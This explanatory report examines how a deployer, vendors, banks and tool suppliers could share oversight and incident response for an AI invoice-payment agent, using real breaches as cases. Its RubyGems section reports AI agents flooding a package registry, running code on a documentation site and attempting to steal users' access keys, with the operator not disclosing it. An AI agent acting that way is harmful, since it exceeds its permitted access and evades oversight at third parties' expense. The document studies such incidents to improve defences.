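Two additions to OAuth, the access standard described earlier, cover parts of this problem. One, from 2013, lets a program request that the identity service cancel a token. The other, from 2015, lets a receiving service check whether a token is still active. But a busy tool would have to check thousands of times a minute, so operators often skip the check or store the results for a while.

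A short expiry time does not keep out an intruder who also has a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. The firm has to cancel the refresh token as well, or the intruder can use it to get another hour of access.

### Broadcasting a cancellation

Under the Shared Signals Framework, the service that cancels access tells the others, so they don't have to keep asking. The OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains standards for signing in, approved the final version in September 2025, together with two companion standards that define the types of notice. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

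1. The online ledger asks the firm's identity service for a "stream" of notices and lists the types it wants.
2. The firm cancels the agent's access. The identity service writes a signed message that identifies the agent's account and states what happened, for example that its session has been revoked.
3. The identity service sends the message to every subscriber, or keeps it for them to collect.
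4. The ledger checks the signature, finds the account in its own records and ends the agent's access.

Whoever runs the ledger decides whether to take the last step, because the framework specifies how to send a notice but doesn't oblige the receiver to act on it. Both sides also need to use the same name for the account. If the agent works under the finance director's login, acting on the notice will lock out the director too. A bank that issues its own tokens probably won't subscribe to a small customer's identity service, so the firm still has to call the bank.

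Large identity companies adopted broadcast notices first. By late 2025, Google was sending security notices to other companies' apps that use its sign-in service, Apple accepted notices from the identity services of businesses and schools, and Okta's threat-protection product could exchange them with other security products. A company that runs one small document reader is much less likely to have set up a stream.

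Microsoft uses a related method among its own services. According to its documentation, tokens can last up to 28 hours because services receive cancellation notices directly, but a notice may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. An intruder making one call every two seconds could make 450 calls during a 15-minute delay, or 50,400 over the life of a new 28-hour token if the notice never arrived.

### Salesloft Drift

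The theft of tokens from Drift, a website chatbot owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, shows how many parties may have to cancel access. Drift held tokens that gave it access to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. Google's threat researchers found that an attacker had used stolen tokens to copy data from those accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, and estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected.

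On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. But Drift also connected to other services. On 28 August, Google disclosed that the attacker had used tokens for Drift's email connection on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google cancelled those tokens and disabled the connection. It then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September.

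Customers had to do the remaining work. The attacker had searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems, which Salesloft and Salesforce could not cancel. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its access tokens in its stolen data and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. A customer that didn't search its own records could have left the attacker with working keys long after 20 August.

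Cancelling access also fails when nobody has a full list of the credentials. In September 2025, Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs the RubyGems registry, removed several people's administrative access. Its review, *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event*, responds to concerns that a former maintainer could still get into the live system afterwards. Gooding (2025) reports in *Ruby Central Faces Backlash After Publishing Incident Timeline on RubyGems Access Dispute* that former maintainers criticised the review. Ruby Central's board later announced that an independent security audit had been inconclusive because key logs no longer existed.

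### Mittwald's tool server

When one company controls the tool, the tokens and the machines, it can do much more of the repair itself. Mittwald, a German web host, offered a tool server through which customers' AI assistants could manage their websites. On 7 November 2026 its managing director, Robert Meyer, published a timeline of an attack on it, which David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, sets out in English:

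| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tests a flaw in the tool server |
| 27 October | The attacker registers a new account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual behaviour, traces it to the tool server and switches the server off |
| 5 November | Mittwald blocks projects with traces of the attacker and disables logins to its control panel and remote access to customers' projects |
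| 6 November | Mittwald finishes examining 56 compromised projects and finds no others |
| 7 November | Mittwald restores the control panel and remote access |

The attacker went unnoticed for eight days but lost access to the tool server on the day Mittwald spotted the problem. The attacker had used the flaw to read session tokens, which prove that a customer has logged in. Each token gave access to every project its owner could reach. Mittwald cancelled all the tokens and, as a precaution, also blocked customers' access keys. It knew who had used the tool server and could email those customers, which the volunteer who maintains the ledger connector could not do.

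Mittwald still couldn't stop and repair the harm alone. It told anyone who had used the tool server since 27 October to change their passwords, delete any keys or remote-access users they didn't recognise, and replace the credentials for databases, email and outside services stored in their projects (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Mittwald*). Checking for unfamiliar users matters because an intruder who adds one during the attack may be able to get back in after Mittwald has cancelled every stolen token. Agencies also had to warn the other users of their projects, and Mittwald gave them template messages for their clients.

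In mid-November, the public still did not know the cause, and the tool server remained offline. Martin (2026) points out in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the flaw could have been in Mittwald's own code or in open-source MCP software. If it was in shared software, other hosts may have the same flaw and no way to know about it.

### Correcting the cause

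Even when the maintainers of a shared component publish a repair, every operator may have to do some of the work. On 20 October 2026, the maintainers of the official MCP developer kit for TypeScript published five security notices and repaired versions. Cornelißen's *MCP-SDK* (2026) explains that installing the repaired version isn't enough for three of the five flaws. One flaw could send one client's reply to another client, and operators have to change their own code to prevent it. Another let a server accept tokens issued for a different service until its operator changed a setting. A customer of a hosted document reader can't easily check whether the operator has made either change.

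The ledger connector depends on one volunteer, who might be unavailable or have lost interest, and who has no legal duty to respond. Because the code is open source, the vendor can repair its own copy. This solves the immediate problem for the vendor's customers, but not for anyone else who installed the bad release. The vendor also has to maintain its own version until it is reconciled with the original. If the volunteer can't be reached, the vendor can still ask the registry to withdraw the release.

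Registries have limited staff too. Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team, who announced the May 2026 attack on the registry, works for the security company Mend.io. The attack took up the small team's time for days.

### The RubyGems uploads

On 11 and 12 May 2026, automated accounts flooded RubyGems with packages. The registry removed more than 500 of them and suspended new sign-ups for about four days. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that sign-ups would reopen only after the registry tightened the limit on how fast accounts could be created and put a firewall in front of the website.

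The registry didn't know who was behind the accounts. On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the uploads to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They had only the published packages to work from. Hundreds of these had "oai" in their names. The agents also used the same methods as OpenAI agents had in another incident, on a German wiki, and sought similar kinds of files. The researchers counted more than 2,000 packages from 11 and 12 May, many more than the registry had said it removed. The registry gave its figure during the clean-up, which may explain part of the gap.

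The agents were apparently collecting public documents, mostly from British local councils. They ran their code and fetched the files through RubyDoc.info, a separate site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages, so a second organisation also had to investigate and repair its service.

Blocking the accounts didn't stop the agents for long. They published five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026). The registry could make uploading harder, but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

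After the report, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026), it described their tasks as "benign" and the information as public, and promised to keep investigating. The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. In a post on the report, Willison (2026) saw two possible explanations: OpenAI either failed to find the attack in its own records or knew about it and chose not to contact the registry.

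OpenAI's description of the tasks doesn't establish what harm they caused. On 12 May, the agents also tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw unknown to the registry. The registry patched the flaw more than two months later, after someone discovered it independently. Kitts and colleagues couldn't tell whether the attempt had succeeded, and the quoted statement doesn't mention it. OpenAI's records of what the agents did could help the registry decide which users, if any, need new keys.

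### When a shutdown hurts uninvolved users

RubyGems suspended new registrations in mid-May because of AI agents run by other people, so new Ruby developers had to wait several days to publish a package. RubyGems limited the damage by letting existing users install and publish packages throughout, according to OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*.

PyPI, the main registry for Python code, has faced similar choices. In March 2024 it blocked new accounts and new projects for more than ten hours to stop an upload campaign (Python Infrastructure, *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended*, 2024). After spammers used inbox.ru addresses to create over 250 accounts and publish more than 1,500 projects, PyPI barred the whole email domain (PyPI, *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations*, 2025). The ban also affects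 ordinary inbox.ru users.

Shutdowns at Mittwald and Salesforce also affected customers whom the attackers had not attacked. When attackers exploited a flaw in Mittwald's company website during the night of 11 to 12 November, Mittwald shut its control panel and remote access again until about midday on 13 November. Customers' websites and mailboxes stayed online during this second shutdown, but even customers who had never used the tool server couldn't manage them. In the Drift case, Salesforce disabled its connections to all of Salesloft's products on 28 August 2025 and restored all except Drift on 7 September, so customers who used only the other products lost the connection for about ten days.

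Removing a package can cause even wider disruption. In March 2016 a programmer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line package, from the npm registry after a dispute over the name of another package. Thousands of projects that depended on it, often without their developers knowing, could not be built until npm restored it about two hours later. npm now normally stops authors from removing packages that others depend on. This protects those projects, but the author of a faulty package may need npm's help to withdraw it.

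In the earlier example, the faulty connector changed account numbers for 12 of the vendor's 300 customers. If each customer makes 1,000 payments a month, stopping every agent for a day delays about 9,600 payments by the 288 unaffected customers. The vendor may have to do this at first, because it doesn't know which 12 customers are affected. Once it can compare the account numbers on the bills with those in the transfer orders, it can release the payments that match and hold only the rest.

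### Effects that nobody can undo

The €4,200 is difficult to recover because the transfer is complete once the money reaches the stranger's account. If the furniture maker's bank asks for it back, the receiving bank has 15 banking business days to answer under the euro transfer scheme's rules, and it normally needs the stranger's consent to return a payment sent to a wrong account number.

A thief who returns stolen data may keep a copy, so the best repair is to make the data useless, which is why Mittwald and Cloudflare replaced keys. Replacement works for passwords, tokens and card numbers, but not for the prices the furniture maker pays its suppliers or the names and contact details in its bills.

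Even reversible actions can be hard to reverse without losing other work. If the agent made 12 wrong entries in the ledger yesterday, the firm could restore the previous night's backup, but it would also lose the 80 correct entries that staff and the agent have made since. Correcting the 12 entries one by one is safer, if the firm can identify them from the logs. The firm can't withdraw an email to a supplier, so it has to send a second one and hope that the supplier hasn't acted on the first.

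An irreversible action should be controlled before it happens, for instance with a one-day hold on payments to new accounts.

### Approving the restart

Restarting the agent can cause new errors even after the software is repaired. Suppose the agent has been off for three days and 100 payments are waiting, but the bookkeeper has already paid 30 urgent ones by hand. If the vendor turns the agent back on, it may pay those 30 again. Someone at the firm therefore has to compare the queue with the bank statement before the vendor releases the queued payments.

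The vendor should check the repair by running a test bill with a known account number through the new connector, confirming that the old release can no longer start, and trying the cancelled tokens to see whether each service refuses them. The vendor can run these tests without knowing every detail of what went wrong, but if it can't explain the original fault, it has less reason to believe the tests cover it. When OpenAI restarted its tests in July, agents were reaching the internet again within a day.

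The vendor can judge whether the connector works, but not whether the firm is ready to resume payments. If the vendor restarts the agent without asking, the firm can keep the bank permission switched off until it finishes its own checks. If the firm wants to restart the agent and the vendor refuses, the firm has to make payments manually or find another supplier.

### What a joint exercise would test

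The parties could find many of these problems before a real incident by practising together. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a discussion exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 experts from government and industry. Such exercises work well for revealing disagreements about who decides, but they can't show whether a cancelled token stops working. The invoice agent's parties would therefore also need a technical test, with a dummy supplier and an account with no real money.

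The exercise could begin at 11 p.m. on a Friday with a report to the volunteer's public address that the connector is changing account numbers. The organisers would tell the volunteer not to reply, and would then measure the following:

| What to test | How to measure it | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Time until the agent takes its last step | The only available switch stops every customer's agent |
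| Cancelled access | A test program calls each service every two seconds with the cancelled token | Any service still accepts calls after the agreed limit |
| Queued work | The organisers leave three dummy payments in different queues | Any of the three goes out |
| Affected users | The vendor lists customers with the bad release, and the organisers compare the list with the installed copies | A copy is missing from the list |
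| Recovery | The firm asks the bank to recall a dummy transfer | Nobody at the bank can take the request before Monday |
| Restart | The vendor asks the firm for approval while one bill is both paid by hand and still queued | The agent pays the bill twice |

Counting the accepted calls takes little effort and gives a result that every party can understand. If the ledger accepts 1,800 calls from the test program after the cancellation, it is probably relying on a one-hour expiry. If it accepts 30, it is probably storing answers for a minute. The parties can then decide whether to shorten the delay or accept it.

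A furniture maker can't expect its bank to join an exercise at 11 p.m. just for its sake. The vendor could run a single exercise for all 300 customers and ask the largest of their banks to take part. The small customers would still need to run the last test themselves, because only their staff know which bills they have paid by hand.

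## How should oversight be divided among the parties?

Somebody has to organise an exercise like that, write down what the parties owe one another and deal with any supplier that won't take part. The deployer could do this through its contracts, or a large platform could do it for every company that trades on it. The companies could also agree on a common rulebook and pay a coordinating body to administer it, or a public authority could supervise the suppliers that many firms depend on.

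| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who pays | Who can compel action | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer leads by contract | The deployer and each supplier, by negotiation | The deployer, in staff time and higher prices | The deployer, but only over companies that signed | Small customers get standard terms, and the suppliers' own suppliers have promised nothing |
| Platform sets terms | The platform | Participants, through fees | The platform, by suspending or removing them | The platform favours its own services, or one bad rule affects everybody |
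| Members share a rulebook | The members, by agreement | Members, through dues | The coordinating body, by fines or expulsion | Decisions are slow, rules are weak, and some companies never join |
| Public authority supervises | Lawmakers and the authority | Taxpayers or the supervised companies | The authority, by orders and fines | It covers only the largest suppliers, in one jurisdiction |

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. The negotiation takes several days, and partway through, someone at the company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000.

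The company could have required its own vendor to promise that the agent would check the limit again before buying. But the seller isn't party to that contract and can reasonably expect to be paid. The marketplace could do more by making every buyer's agent confirm the terms before a sale and giving buyers a day to cancel. If the buyers and sellers wrote the rules together, they could adopt the same cancellation period, but the sellers would probably want to shorten it to an hour. A public authority could make the cancellation period compulsory everywhere, although changing the law might take years.

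The furniture maker has little choice for now, because no platform or rulebook covers all eight parties to its payments and it is too small to lead by contract. Its vendor is better placed to do that. If the vendor pays the document-reading company €30 a month for each of its 300 customers, it spends €9,000 a month and can probably negotiate with that company, but it still can't negotiate with the furniture maker's bank.

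Public supervision would help least with the smaller parties. European supervisors chose which of the banks' technology suppliers to oversee based partly on how many banks rely on each one. Neither the document reader nor the volunteer would come close to qualifying, although either could cause a wrong payment.

### What a common rulebook can add

The federated governance that Reid and colleagues describe relies on shared technical systems as well as common rules. They compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow the same international framework. They also cite a 2025 trial in which 13 banks worked through Swift, the interbank messaging network, to detect fraud from shared patterns without sharing customers' data.

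Several of the controls in the report are ones that no organisation could introduce alone:

- The agreement defines important words. In the invoice chain, "paid" could mean that the agent sent the order or that the money arrived, and a connector that confuses the two will mark unpaid bills as settled.
- Members must report incidents to one another and prepare a joint response in advance.
- Members test their systems together in a shared environment.
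- The agreement names who settles disputes and what evidence counts.
- The shared system gives people time to cancel a commitment before it becomes final.

Most of these would work as well for tools as for the interacting agents that the report is about.

Membership of a coordinating body matters because an organisation that restrains itself voluntarily can lose out to others that don't. Reid and colleagues discuss this problem for organisations whose agents draw on a shared resource, and suppliers have a similar one. If one supplier of a document reader pays for night cover and its competitor doesn't, the competitor can charge less, and customers may not notice the difference until something goes wrong at night. A rule for all members removes that advantage. Their report cites older research which found that shared resources can survive with monitoring, enforceable limits and penalties that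 increase with repeated breaches. A body that can only expel members will probably hesitate to punish a late incident report, so it also needs smaller penalties.

Reid and colleagues list two open problems. The first is that agents built with Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's frameworks may not be able to use the same shared systems, and no institution has clear responsibility for making their identity systems work together. The second is that no participant can realistically simulate the others' agents. Organisations therefore need a lasting test environment where each can enter its own agents, and researchers are still working out how to build one. Reid and colleagues' framework is a set of proposals, and their report has no results from a group that adopted all of it.

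### Cloud computing, payment cards and software flaws

Other industries have divided duties between companies for decades. Large cloud hosts, for example, publish a "shared responsibility" model. In Amazon's version, the host looks after its buildings, machines and core software, and customers look after their own data, settings and access rights. This makes it clear who should fix what, but it doesn't ensure that customers do their part well. In 2019 an intruder got past a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One and took data on about 106 million people from Amazon's cloud. The firewall was the bank's responsibility, and a US regulator fined the bank $80 million. But Amazon could make such mistakes less dangerous for all its customers, and later that year it released a more secure version of the service that the intruder had exploited.

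An agent's suppliers could copy the cloud model's published division of duties. They could also learn from what Amazon did afterwards, since the company that controls the default settings can often prevent more harm than any customer. But the cloud model divides duties between two parties to one contract, and doesn't cover a bank or a volunteer the host has never dealt with.

Card networks come closer to a chain of many parties. Visa and Mastercard each bind thousands of banks to a rulebook, and the banks pass the rules on to shops by contract. The rules set deadlines and evidence requirements for disputes, and the network makes the final decision. The networks also change behaviour by deciding who pays for fraud. From October 2015, their American rules generally put the cost of counterfeit-card fraud on the shop's side or the card issuer's, whichever had not adopted chip technology. Visa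 later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers had fallen 87% by March 2019. Some criminals moved to online fraud, which chips don't prevent.

A similar rule would suit tool suppliers, because under the liability caps described earlier, the document reader's supplier bears less than a tenth of the loss from the tool's mistake. The rule would be hard to enforce, however, because an agent's tool calls can contain almost anything and pass through no common network, whereas every card payment consists of a few standard fields and passes through a network that can refuse it. Card networks are already adapting to payments made by agents. Reid and colleagues note that Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made the purchase.

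Coordinated disclosure of software flaws works without a contract or a central network. A researcher tells the maker about a flaw privately and publishes it after a deadline, which for Google's Project Zero team is normally 90 days. By mid-2019, Google reported that makers had fixed more than 95% of the flaws the team found by their deadlines. There was no comparison group, and Google is harder to ignore than most researchers, but the deadline seems to work on companies that have no obligation to the researcher. When one flaw affects many products, a coordinator such as the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University can contact the makers together.

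A ninety-day deadline is far too long for a connector that is sending money to strangers. The method is also designed for flaws in products. OpenAI notified JFrog quickly and Hugging Face slowly, which suggests that a company that reports flaws well can still be bad at reporting incidents. Incident reporting could use the method's combination of a private warning, a coordinator and a fixed publication date, with the deadline set in hours or days.

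### Does a shared duty become nobody's duty?

If eight parties share oversight, each may assume that another is doing it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents. In the main test, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient.

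No agent could meet both goals, so each had to choose between caution and cost. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Even treating only 27 patients, all of them with sepsis, and discharging the other 73 would cost (27 × $4,000) + (73 × $500) = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They tested five Anthropic models, running each setup about 30 times with each model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only five points and one point for the remaining two.

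An AI reviewer then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did less of all three in the Mythos Preview runs. Across the models, these behaviours accounted statistically for most of the gap:

| Set-up | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
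|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

Only the lead and the document together reliably brought the team back to the single agent's level. It did not reliably help to have agents review one another's work, to tell every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, or to require programmers to report concerns to the manager. In a second task, recommending news articles, combining the lead and the document worked with four of the five models and partly with the fifth, although the link to diffused responsibility was weaker.

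This supports naming one coordinator, but it is only suggestive evidence for organisations. The agents shared a goal and a workspace, and the lead could edit any file, whereas no coordinator in the invoice chain can edit the bank's software. Companies also have competing interests, and admitting a fault can cost them money. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and two of the four authors work there. The safety score also rewarded caution regardless of the consequences, so a coordinator who held every doubtful payment would score well even if suppliers went unpaid.

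In the same experiment, one agent working alone did much better than an ordinary team, a result that a supporter of central control could cite. The furniture maker can't merge its bank, its vendor and a volunteer into one organisation, but it can give a coordinator powers in advance by contract, so that the person overseeing the agent has the authority that Passi and Singh call for.

### Power over rivals

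A platform that sets safety rules can also use them against competitors. Suppose the vendor's cloud host runs a marketplace for tools and sells its own document reader. It could require every supplier to answer emergencies within 15 minutes. This would cost the host almost nothing because it already has staff on duty, but a ten-person company couldn't afford it. The host could also take three months to approve a rival's update, and either the requirement or the delay could look like a safety precaution.

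Reid and colleagues don't resolve this, because their report leaves out market failures and treats a platform's own agents as ordinary participants. The card networks also show the risk. Merchants have fought them in court over fees for two decades, and in 2015 the European Union capped some of those fees by law.

The usual reply is to limit the platform's discretion by requiring it to publish its rules, apply them to its own products, give reasons when it removes a supplier, let an outsider hear appeals, and let customers take their logs and permission settings elsewhere. These limits would help, but a six-week appeal could bankrupt a small supplier, so the platform should normally restrict a doubtful tool before removing it. In an emergency the platform has to act first and explain afterwards, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the emergency was real or a pretext.

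### What small firms and volunteers can carry

Staffing a phone around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. At €40,000 each, four jobs cost €160,000 a year, which a small supplier can't pay. An on-call rota is much cheaper, because if the vendor pays one engineer an extra €300 a week to keep a phone switched on, it spends €15,600 a year, or €52 for each of its 300 customers. The furniture maker would pay about €4 a month more and wouldn't need its own night shift.

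Duties should therefore go to the smallest number of parties that can perform them and spread the cost. But a vendor with ten customers would have to charge each of them €1,560 a year for the same rota. Several small vendors could share a rota through a trade association or a security company, provided the person who answers can stop each vendor's agents.

Volunteers shouldn't have to take on any duties. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. About a dozen technology companies then pledged $100,000 a year each to a fund for essential open-source projects. They could have funded this work earlier for far less than the flaw cost them.

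If the vendor added 50 cents a month to each customer's bill, it could send €150 a month to the volunteer who maintains the ledger connector. That would be fair and might pay for better testing, but it wouldn't oblige the volunteer to answer at 11 p.m. The vendor would still have to test each release and be ready to repair its own copy.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

Outside auditors could check whether companies keep their promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess them and a board committee to review the findings, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'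 AI development*. The text also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". The accord is one page long and contains no penalties, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

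The dates make the promises easier to check, and an auditor with access to internal records might have asked why OpenAI's incident responders didn't know what another team had seen in May. But each company chooses its auditor and writes the standards the auditor will apply. In *Schellman CEO*, an article about a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, the US Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and the AI accord has no equivalent.

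A good audit can also miss a weak supplier. In September 2013, assessors certified that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. Within weeks, attackers entered its network with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took about 40 million card numbers.

The accord doesn't appear to cover tool suppliers. None of the December commitments mentions them, and the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In the wrong-payment case, the model worked as intended and copied the number the connector gave it. The companies also said they would work to keep their AI tools from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways". That promise might protect an organisation like Hugging Face, but it doesn't give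 the furniture maker a right to a tool supplier's logs.

Microsoft and Amazon, which both run large cloud services, also did not sign the accord, though they attended the White House lunch. Of the eight parties to the invoice payment, the accord would therefore cover only the model provider, if it is one of the six signatories, and the cloud host, if it is Google. Auditors could extend their reach a little by testing the links to other organisations. For example, they could send a warning from an unfamiliar address and time how long it takes to reach someone who can stop an agent.

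### A division for the invoice agent

The vendor is probably the best coordinator for the furniture maker's agent because it has the records of tool calls, knows which release each customer has and can spread the cost of night cover across customers. Reid and colleagues argue that every agent should have an identifiable party answerable for its actions. The contract should name a person at the vendor, with a deputy.

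The table shows one possible division. The vendor, the furniture maker and the document-reading company could agree to these terms in two contracts. The model provider, cloud host, bank and card service will normally offer only their standard terms, so those rows list what the vendor and the firm should look for when they choose a service.

| Party | Main duties | Emergency contact | Response time |
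|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor (coordinator) | Keep the lists of components, releases and contacts; pass on warnings; hold doubtful payments | On-call engineer, at any hour | Answer in 30 minutes; hold payments within an hour |
| Furniture maker | Set payment rules; keep a checked list of suppliers' accounts; call the bank | Finance director, then the bookkeeper | One hour in working hours; otherwise 9 a.m. on the next working day |
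| Document-reading company | Give 14 days' notice of changes; report known errors; preserve records on request | On-call phone, for vendors only | Four hours |
| Model provider | Give notice of model changes; preserve a task's records on request | Business support desk | One working day |
| Cloud host | Isolate a machine on request; keep connection records | Paid support line | One hour |
| Volunteer | None; the vendor tests each release and follows the bug reports | Public bug page | None |
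| Bank | Warn of mismatched names; block the agent; request the return of a transfer | Fraud line, at any hour | Immediately for a block |
| Card service | Freeze the card | App or phone | A few minutes |

The furniture maker also authorizes the vendor's on-call engineer in advance to hold any payment to a new or changed account until the end of the next working day, without asking anyone. Otherwise, the engineer would be able to stop the agent but lack the authority to do so. All other payments continue during the hold.

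Suppose a researcher reports the faulty connector to the vendor at 11 p.m. on a Friday. The vendor's engineer answers by 11.30 and puts the hold in place by 11.40. At 1,000 payments a month, the agent sends about one payment in those 40 minutes, compared with about 44 in the earlier example, where the warning took 32 hours to pass along the chain. The vendor then looks for customers who have already paid a changed account and calls their emergency contacts. If the finance director doesn't answer, the recall of the €4,200 has to wait until Monday, so the firm might let the vendor report suspected errors directly to the firm's bank.

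The vendor has a conflict of interest because it chose the connector and may have to pay for the damage. It should therefore send the furniture maker a copy of the affected task's log within one working day, whether or not it accepts blame. The furniture maker should also have the document-reading company's emergency number, in case the vendor is slow to call.

The two contracts also need a rule for disagreements:

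1. Either the vendor or the furniture maker can hold the affected payments, and the other can't release them before the end of the next working day. Whoever imposes the hold must give a written reason within four hours.
2. After that, the furniture maker decides whether a payment goes out, because the money belongs to the firm. If the vendor still considers the software unsafe, it can refuse to run the agent, and the firm's staff pay the bill by hand.
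3. The agent restarts only when both agree.
4. Nobody delays a hold or a repair to argue about the cost. An independent expert named in the contract settles that later, for a fixed fee of €500, from records that both sides have preserved.

The fee is high for a dispute over €4,200, but much lower than the cost of a lawsuit. The furniture maker could still lose money under these rules if the vendor holds a legitimate payment and the timber merchant charges interest for the delay. The contract should say that the vendor doesn't owe compensation for a hold it imposed in good faith, or the vendor's engineers will hesitate to hold payments.
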